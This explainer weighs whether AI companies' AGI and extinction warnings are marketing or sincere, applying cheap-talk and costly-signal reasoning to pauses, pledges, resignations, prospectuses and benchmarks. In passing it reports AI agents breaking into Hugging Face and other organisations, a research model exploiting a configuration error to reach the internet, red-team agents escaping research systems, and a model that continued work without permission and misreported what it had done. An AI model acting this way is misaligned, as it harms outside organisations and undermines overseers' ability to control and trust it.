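The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI agents and the end of civilisation attract press coverage and impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth a massive share of society's resources. Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI,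 "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and thinks the risks can be real. As he points out, investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the 2023 open letter called for a pause, but this doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money.

Two days after Coxon's posts, Peck (2026) reported financial analysts' reactions to them in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that clients don't ask whether a company might end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was just what a company wants before it sells shares. Peck explains that danger can even help the companies, because businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. This explanation fits warnings about hackers who use AI better than warnings about human extinction, which customers can hardly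 buy protection against.

The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says that Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, and that he and other AI company leaders now talk more about lost jobs and cyberattacks. If warnings of extinction were such good marketing, it would be odd for the leaders to drop them, as they seem to have done. Coxon's remark that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, if accurate, also counts against Marx.

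The article gives another reason why warnings might work as marketing. Studies since the 1940s have found that people can make an argument more persuasive by admitting its weaknesses, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. An executive who talks about risks may therefore seem more trustworthy when he talks about benefits. Amodei gave nearly the opposite account of his own choices in a 2024 essay, where he explained that he had mostly avoided discussing AI's benefits because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) calls this a way of claiming exemption from criticism of AGI hype before adding to that hype at length.

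Together, the critics treat a company's promises, its warnings and even its worry about sounding like an advertiser as marketing. They may be right in each case, but if anything a company says counts as marketing, its statements can't be used to test their theory. A better test would be whether the warnings bring in money.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term *criti-hype*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains it as criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. One example is emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Senator Jeff Merkley worried in 2021 that governments could use it to pick out dissidents with extreme accuracy. The paper argues that such criticism supports the makers' claim that the software works, which could help them sell it for other uses where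 people have no protection. Rules written for a mythical version of a technology also won't protect people from the harm the real one does.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode, applies the idea to fears about AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that such fears draw attention and resources away from urgent problems and consolidate control. (Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such distraction in individuals.)

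Vinsel's term "criti-hype" suits outside critics who repeat a company's claims better than it suits the company itself, whose warnings are closer to ordinary publicity. It also applies only if those claims are inflated. Critics of emotion recognition can cite separate evidence that the software doesn't do what its makers promise, but people disagree about whether claims about AGI are inflated, so calling a warning about AGI criti-hype assumes that they are.

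### Pauses, share prices and people with nothing to sell

Big Technology rejects the marketing theory because the warnings might hurt the companies. After Coxon resigned, politicians called for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". Some investors were also worried. Paul Kedrosky, himself an investor, told Peck that talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's holdings.

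Big Technology thought the episode could hurt both companies' share offerings, but Anthropic's went ahead in November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that they ended the first day 17% higher. Together with a private sale, the offering raised more than $100 billion. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes it as the biggest public stock offering ever, despite public anxiety about AI. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own prospectus put "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at the top of its list of risks.

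So the warnings didn't make the offering fail, but nobody can say whether they helped. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year had risen by 1,300% to $16.3 billion, which is a more ordinary reason to buy shares. Tangermann reports that the company fell well short of the $2 trillion valuation people had once expected. That shortfall isn't good evidence for Big Technology's argument either, because technology shares had been falling since early October and a scandal at Nvidia had unsettled investors. The political consequences may be more serious. Lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress, though voters can dislike data centres for reasons other than fear of extinction.

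The share price is also very weak evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) notes that investors will profit if the fears are overblown and that nothing will matter if they are right. Every other investment would be worthless in that case too, so even a frightened investor has no reason to put the money elsewhere.

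Another reply is that some people held these views before they had anything to sell. In 1970, Good suggested an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book of warnings, *Superintelligence*. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement in December 2015 that human-level AI could do immense good or immense damage. The AI Now Institute quotes that announcement as proof that boosters and doomers reinforce the same vision. But it came years before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's founders didn't invent the danger to sell a chatbot. They did need researchers and donors, however, and a frightening project can attract both. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, also quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

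People without a company to promote say similar things. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, as Prospect acknowledges. More than 350 people signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that year, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists academics as well as executives among them. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can expect rewards of their own, including podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

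This reply supports the warnings better than it supports the dates. The 2023 statement gave no date. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers published in March 2025 and cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has progressed a good deal since the survey, and AGI could arrive by other methods. Still, it is hard to claim that academics generally agreed with the companies about timing.

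### Sincere, useful and true

Whether a speaker believes a claim, whether the claim benefits the speaker and whether it is true are separate questions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) distinguishes between them when he discusses Coxon. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and thinks Coxon's posts help show what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but he thinks those beliefs are wrong.

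The Straits Times treats two warnings as examples of the same tactic. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and the article says that its eventual release only stirred more intrigue about the company. In 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected companies. Both companies got publicity, but their motives don't explain the difference in their evidence. OpenAI had only been able to describe what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to previously unknown flaws that Mythos had found in several operating systems, evidence that the article itself calls unsettling.

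The table gives a few cases in which the three answers come apart.

| Statement | Sincere? | Useful to the speaker? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: powered flight is fifty years away | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | No |
| Schank, 1984: disappointed companies will turn against AI | Probably | No | Largely |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis next year | Unknown | Yes | No |
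| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse GPT-2 | Unknown | Yes | Right kind of harm, too early a model |
| Anthropic, 2026: Mythos can find serious software flaws | Probably | Yes | Yes, on the evidence so far |
| Coxon, 2026: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Probably | Perhaps | Open |

If an executive who privately expected AGI in 2060 announced it for 2028 to raise money, and it arrived in 2028, the announcement would have been correct even though the executive was lying. Cases like this are hard to document, because people have no reason to admit they lied about a prediction that came true.

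### Why AI companies fill up with believers

Many people who say that AGI is near seem to believe it. Their belief is weaker evidence for the claim than it sounds, because someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason than a sceptic to apply to a company trying to build it.

Suppose there are 10,000 qualified researchers and 10% of them think AGI is near. Half of these believers apply to an AGI company, but only 2% of the others do, so the company receives applications from 500 believers and 180 doubters. If it hires at random from these applicants, about 74% of its staff will sincerely believe AGI is near, although 90% of the field disagrees.

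Now suppose that impressive results double the share of believers in the field to 20%. The company would get 1,000 applications from believers and 160 from doubters, so 86% of its new staff would be believers. A survey of the whole field would show that belief in imminent AGI had doubled. An outsider who talked only to the company's staff might not notice the change, because most of the staff would have said that AGI was near both before and after the results.

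The effect may grow stronger after hiring, because people who lose faith in AGI are more likely to leave and those who stay work with colleagues who agree. According to Prospect, the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. Selection for belief in AGI may also explain why AGI researchers were the most optimistic group in Armstrong and Sotala's corrected figures.

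Insiders have the advantage of seeing results before anyone else. Their opinions may reflect what they have seen as well as the tendency of people who already believe AGI is near to join these companies, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each matters. Someone who joined as a sceptic and changed their mind because of what they saw is a better witness than someone who joined because they already believed AGI was near.

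### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that wants to hire Sally, who may have high or low ability. The firm has a demanding job for someone with high ability and an easier job for someone with low ability. If Sally would find the easier job boring when her ability is high and the demanding job miserable when it is low, she and the firm both want the right match, so the firm can believe what she says about her ability.

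But suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whether or not her ability is high. She will then claim high ability either way. The firm knows this, so it learns nothing from her claim.

Suppose an AI company knows whether AGI is near, and investors will give it $10 billion if they believe that it is. The company gains the money whether its claim is true or false, and gains nothing by staying silent. If investors took such claims at face value, a company far from AGI would make one too. Investors who understand this expect the same claim from both types of company. If they thought beforehand that one in ten such companies was close to AGI, they should still think so afterwards.

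Investors may learn nothing from a company's announcement that AGI is near, even if its staff sincerely believe it. If the staff would have believed it whether or not it was true, they would have made the announcement either way.

The weakest assumption in the model is that a company gains exactly as much from a false claim as from a true one. Shareholders may sue, disappointed customers may leave, and a company that seems close to AGI may attract regulators. Farrell and Rabin also note that people don't seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should. So an announcement probably carries a little information.

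*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. Suppose an AI company knows how far it has progressed towards AGI on a scale from 0 to 100, while listeners start out thinking every value equally likely. The company would like listeners to believe a figure 10 points higher than the true one. It can't credibly give an exact number, because it would always be tempted to exaggerate. But it can credibly choose between two vague statements, such as "we have a long way to go" and "we are getting close".

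A formula in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, which treats an error twice as large as four times as bad, puts the dividing line between the two statements at 30. Listeners guess 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, when a company says it has a long way to go, and 65 when it says it is getting close. A company at 20 would like them to guess 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it admits that it has a long way to go. If the company wanted to seem 25 or more points further along than it was, no dividing line would work and both statements would be meaningless.

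If looking too close to AGI brings pauses and regulation, as Big Technology objects, companies have a reason not to exaggerate too much, and their claims deserve some weight. They deserve almost none if Marx is right and fear only brings in money.

A speaker can also be informative on one question but not on another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The seller will always say that the goods are worth buying, but has no reason to mislead the buyer about which is better. Honest advice about which is better raises the chance of a sale in the example from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a company's remark that its AI is better at programming than at running robots might be informative even if its remarks about AGI weren't. The logic fails if the seller earns more from one of the goods. Anthropic sells a popular programming tool,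 so even this comparison would be suspect if it came from Anthropic.

Speakers who expect to need an audience again have a further reason to be accurate. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge only by what the speaker does. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but may at some point gain more by using that credibility to deceive. Suppose a company gains $1 billion a year because people trust its forecasts. A false claim that brought in $30 billion but destroyed that trust would earn the company as much as thirty years of honesty.

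A good record on small matters, such as test scores or release dates, is less reassuring when a company stands to gain far more from a new claim than from its earlier ones. Anthropic's offering in November raised over $100 billion. If the company had announced just before the offering that AGI was imminent, listeners would have had more reason to be suspicious than in an ordinary month, even if all its previous forecasts had come true.

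### How much a motive should count

Showing that an AI company benefits from saying AGI is near doesn't refute the claim, because whether AGI is near depends on the technology. Drug companies also profit from saying that their drugs work, and many drugs do work. Critics have motives too. Paris Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, whose listeners presumably like to hear criticism of technology companies, but that has no bearing on whether the criticism is right.

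A company's motive to claim that AGI is near makes the claim weaker evidence, because the company might make it whether or not it was true. But people who conclude from this motive that AGI must be far off are mistaking a reason to ignore the claim for evidence against it.

A company's motive matters most when listeners have only its word, as they do for OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern. It matters much less for the software flaws that Mythos found, because the makers of that software can check whether the flaws exist.

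## What can a speaker do to make the claim credible?

An announcement that AGI is near gives listeners little information if the company would have made it regardless of what it believed. A speaker who believes the claim can make it more credible by publishing a forecast that others can score, accepting a loss that an insincere speaker would avoid, making a promise that is hard to break, or telling investors and staff the same thing as the public. These steps can show that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong about AGI.

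### A date, a definition and a judge

Other people can score a forecast only if the forecaster states what will happen, by when, and who will decide whether it happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Someone who gives two events a 90% chance and sees only one of them happen gets 0.01 for the first and 0.81 for the second, an average of 0.41. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% each time would have done better, because that scores 0.25 whatever happens.

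Exaggeration makes the score worse on average. Suppose an executive privately thinks a result has a 60% chance of arriving next year. If he says 60%, he can expect a score of 0.24. If he says 90%, he can expect a worse score of 0.33. This penalty only deters people who care about their score, and an executive may well care more about the investment that the 90% forecast brings in.

Two forecasts are also too few to judge anyone by. A forecaster whose 90% predictions come true nine times out of ten still has a 19% chance of scoring 0.41 or worse on two of them. Forecasters can also get good scores by choosing easy questions. A sceptic who had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving each year since 1956 would have a nearly perfect score. Brier scores are therefore most useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

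Some people who expect AI to transform society have good records on short-range questions. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews says Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their errors were mostly underestimates of AI companies' revenue. Their record is a reason to listen to them about AGI, but not a strong one, because a year's growth in test scores and revenue is much easier to predict than the arrival of AGI.

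Amodei made a less precise prediction in September 2026. He warned that in six to twelve months an AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That puts the date between March and September 2027. But "could" gives no probability, and it is hard to think of a safe way to check whether a system can take over the internet. If nothing has happened by October 2027, Amodei can reply that the ability existed and nobody used it. He could have made the claim much easier to check by giving a probability and naming a test on a closed network and an outside body to run it.

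OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, is more precise. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The rating is part of an existing safety framework, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters as the capabilities of Astra and Sol grew. But OpenAI rates its own models, just as it decided for itself that it had built a research intern.

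### When a sacrifice is informative

A costly signal is an action that is worth its cost to someone who believes a claim but not to someone who is only pretending to. It must satisfy *G* < *C* < *G* + *V*, where *C* is the cost, *G* is what anyone would gain from the action, and *V* is the extra benefit that only a believer expects, so a large cost alone is not enough.

Suppose a pause in training costs an AI company $2 billion in delayed sales and earns it goodwill worth $500 million. A company that fears its next model also expects the pause to spare it $4 billion in damage, so it pauses for a total benefit of $4.5 billion. A company that sees no danger would gain only the $500 million, so it keeps training. A pause would then reveal what the company believes. But if pausing also prevents lawsuits and calms regulators, it might be worth $3 billion even to a company that sees no danger.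 Both companies would then pause, and listeners couldn't tell which one fears its model.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run. The post cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. In a separate post, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, all training or any product for customers. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's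 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

OpenAI had strong reasons to pause that were unrelated to AGI. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of those organisations might complain to a regulator or sue. OpenAI also needed to repair its security. During the September pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found further weaknesses during an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

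The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about the systems it had, but weak evidence about when it expects AGI, because a company certain that AGI was fifty years away would still have had to stop its agents from hacking strangers. Holding back the largest planned run is slightly stronger evidence of its timeline, because that decision concerned a model it had not yet finished. OpenAI also gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for urgency.

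On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In tests it had sometimes continued a project without asking permission and had not always accurately reported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The timing was awkward for OpenAI. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) notes that the company was about to hold its developer conference, where it had launched products in the past.

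But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. The replacement may also have been easier to sell. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

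Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Its models had also gained access to other companies' systems, so it had much the same legal and security reasons to pause as OpenAI did. Its pause is therefore equally weak evidence about AGI.

### Shares given up and careers begun early

NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he had worked there long enough to keep his equity. He resigned about two months before the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he could have lost his shares by refusing. OpenAI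 later said it would not take them away.

Shares are worth less to someone who expects the world to end before they can spend the money. Giving them up therefore costs a believer less than a pretender, as a costly signal requires. The difference is small at Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction, which would reduce the shares' value by only about a tenth, so giving them up would still be a real sacrifice. An optimist who thinks AGI is near has a reason to keep the shares, because they might soar. Someone who thinks AGI is far off and the company is overpriced can leave at little cost, and so can someone who has already sold most of their shares.

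A resignation alone therefore doesn't show what someone believes about AGI. But Coxon had said he feared future systems, not current ones, so his resignation, unlike the companies' pauses, was a response to something he expected soon. He may also have wanted a career as a critic, but that seems unlikely to have been the more profitable choice unless he had very few shares in the company he left, which was about to hold the largest public offering on record.

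Matthews describes people who made a different kind of sacrifice. In 2015, he went to a conference of effective altruists as a journalist and was surprised by how much they talked about AI. He then wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. He now thinks he was obviously wrong. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who went on to shape Claude's personality; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the research group Redwood Research.

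In 2015 there was little to gain from faking a belief in AI and building a career on its dangers, so these people were probably sincere. Some gave up more than others. Olah already had a job in AI at Google, and Askell and Shlegeris moved into AI safety full-time only later. They also disagreed about how dangerous AI was. According to Matthews, they shared an openness to the idea that AI would probably improve quickly and might matter enormously, which is much weaker than a forecast of AGI by a particular year.

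Matthews is also more likely to remember the people whose bets succeeded. He does mention the Extropians, a group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. He now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk. An early sacrifice doesn't show whether someone's later statements are sincere. Olah's career choice is evidence of what he believed before AI made anyone rich, but he now has a founder's interest in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

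### Promises kept and withdrawn

A promise can show whether a speaker believes the claim if keeping it hurts the speaker and breaking it hurts even more. In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train a more capable model unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. In February 2026 it removed the pledge, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was arguing for a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions.

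The original pledge immediately earned Anthropic a reputation for caution, but most of the burden would come later. Anthropic withdrew it when models were becoming powerful enough for it to matter. A company that never meant to keep the pledge would have done the same, but so might a sincere one. If two companies are level and one stops for a year, the other can still build AGI on its original schedule, and the more careful company loses its influence. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic believes about AGI, though it is much better evidence of how far to trust the company's next promise.

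Seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety work. This suggests that he thinks those levels are close. But Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry. It gives up little by calling for a slowdown that depends on rivals who haven't agreed.

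Amodei promised more on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do, but he gave no threshold and named nobody to decide when Anthropic had broken the promise. He may have meant only that Anthropic would hold back an individual model until it seemed safe, which it could do while still refusing to slow down alone.

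Anthropic's ownership makes this promise easier to keep but no easier to enforce, so anyone who relies on it is relying mainly on the founders. The Tech Portal reports that the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, so other shareholders can't outvote them, whether they want faster growth or more caution. A trust elects four of the seven directors, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

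OpenAI has also loosened its rules. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that OpenAI's safety framework used to ban the release of any model above "medium" risk. A revision let the company consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and even "critical" ones if a competitor had already released something similar. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the work on the update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. Both GPT-6.2 models have a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity, and OpenAI released them with extra safeguards. Whether the old rule would have allowed this depends on how far the safeguards reduce the risk.

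In September 2026 OpenAI also wrote that it would slow or stop work whenever continuing posed an "unacceptable safety risk", and cited its August pause as an example. The pause supports the pledge, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, so outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken the pledge.

### What each audience hears

If a company tells investors, regulators and employees the same thing about how near AGI is, that is some evidence that it believes what it says. Investors want growth, regulators want safety, and employees can see for themselves how well the models work, so a company that only wanted to sell something would be tempted to tell each group something different. However, a company can also repeat the same exaggeration to everyone.

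Anthropic's prospectus went to investors and the American securities regulator. Its warning about existential risk broadly matches what Amodei says in public. According to Boston 25 News, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus earlier in the year.

The length of that section is weak evidence of what the founders believe. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors may sue a company that leaves out a risk, but listing an improbable one has almost no downside. Anthropic had particular reason to be thorough because, Moran reports, advocacy groups are suing it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

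The prospectus's description of the business is more revealing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and treats most control problems as ordinary engineering. If fear of extinction were mainly a way to sell shares, the prospectus would probably emphasise it more. If Mowshowitz is right, and Coxon was right that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the company sounds most worried when talking to its own staff and least worried when talking to investors.

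Anthropic has been fairly consistent about what it is trying to build. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as defining "Powerful AI" as systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". In public, Amodei has similarly compared such AI to Nobel Prize winners. OpenAI has been less consistent. It tells the public that its mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, but its contract with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI by $100 billion in profits. OpenAI could therefore meet one audience's definition of AGI without meeting the other's.

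Spending plans are harder to fake. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The total equals about 13 years of sales at the rate of its latest quarter. A company that privately expected AI to stall would risk bankruptcy by committing this much. But the commitments may be less firm than they sound. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* puts the payments that Anthropic can't avoid at $417 billion or more, and says that figure could nearly double with contracts that are only planned or that the company can cancel. Shareholders would also bear much of the loss if the plan failed.

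Even the firm commitments show only that Anthropic expects sales to grow enormously, which could happen without AGI if enough companies bought its programming tools.

Anthropic has disclosed less about what it spends on safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power used for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, and that the draft prospectus gave no figure. Amodei said on the day of the offering that the hardest safety work was still to come. The 6% share is compatible with his statement, because nobody knows the right share and some safety work needs people more than computers. But if he means it, the share should rise, and Anthropic could publish it every quarter.

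### Worry about today's models and belief in AGI

Both companies' pauses and the shelved release show concern about present systems, which someone could have without believing that AGI is near. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of that belief, because he gave up money over what he expected to happen within a few years. Anthropic's spending and its plan to have AI build better AI suggest that its leaders expect rapid progress, though not necessarily AGI by a particular date. The early careers show a sincere belief that AI would matter, but not a belief about when.

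| Case | Precision | Cost to a pretender | Commitment | Consistency | Belief it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Clear dates and scope, no forecast | Low, given the legal and security reasons | Fits its pledge to slow down | Same account in both posts | Present systems need better safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No forecast | Low: a delay of weeks | Replacement released in November | Fits its public safety claims | This model was not ready |
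| Anthropic's paused training environments | No forecast | Low, for the same reasons as OpenAI's | Temporary | Fits its public warnings | Present systems need better safeguards |
| Coxon's resignation | A date, but only "could" | Probably high | Hard to reverse | Posts and interviews agree | Dangerous AI may be near |
| Careers begun before AI paid | No date | High at the time | Kept for years | Not tested | AI would matter greatly |
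| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | No agreed measure of adequate safety | Low when made | Withdrawn in 2026 | Later policies differ | Unclear |
| Amodei's warning and call to slow down | A date, but no odds or judge | Low while it depends on rivals | November promise untested | Milder in the prospectus | Dangerous AI may be near |
| Anthropic's computing contracts | Amounts and due dates | High, but shared with shareholders | Partly binding | Fits its public forecasts | Rapid growth, with or without AGI |
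| OpenAI's self-improvement rating | Set category, judged by OpenAI | Some extra monitoring | OpenAI can revise the framework | Fits its research goals | AI is speeding up AI research |

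## Which evidence does not depend on the speaker?

Listeners also need evidence about AGI that they can check without trusting the speaker. OpenAI provided some when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Mathematicians already knew that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped lower it to 186. The company published the proof, so any mathematician who knows the field can check it. But the proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did, and a theorem about primes is weak evidence of when machines will do most intellectual work.

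Few claims about AGI come with a proof. Most of the evidence comes from tests and measurements, and how much a listener must take on trust depends on who designed and ran them.

| Kind of evidence | Who designs the test | Who runs it | What a listener still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | The company | The company | The company's definitions, data and honesty |
| Company test with outside audit | The company | The company | That the auditor saw what mattered |
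| Outside test with company access | An outsider | An outsider, using data or models from the company | That the company supplied the right material and let the outsider report freely |
| Fully outside test | An outsider | An outsider, using a public model | The outsider's methods |

An audit can expose a weak argument even when the company did all the measuring. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automating AI research and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a survey on the use of Anthropic's model weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

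Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. An outsider can design a bad test, and a company can measure itself honestly.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and reach it efficiently. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one piece of test software and 99.9% with another.

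A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort setting, but never below 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned.

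ARC Prize considers both scores legitimate. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see how well a model performs with its maker's own tools. But it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

OpenAI says on its launch page that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". In a footnote, it says that it used its own harness, with two settings changed to better match real-world performance, and that the changes did not specifically target this test. A table lists the 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize announced only with Astra that it would start reporting both kinds of result, so the fair comparison is probably between Opus 5's 30.2% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

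The two organisations also differed on what the result meant. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. So the 99.9% score wouldn't have settled whether Astra was AGI, even if everyone had accepted it.

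ARC Prize did depend on OpenAI for access. The launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praising the result, so he must have seen it before the release. But ARC Prize's researchers had expected AI to need more moves than people to solve a game. They had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, although it did so with OpenAI's context features.

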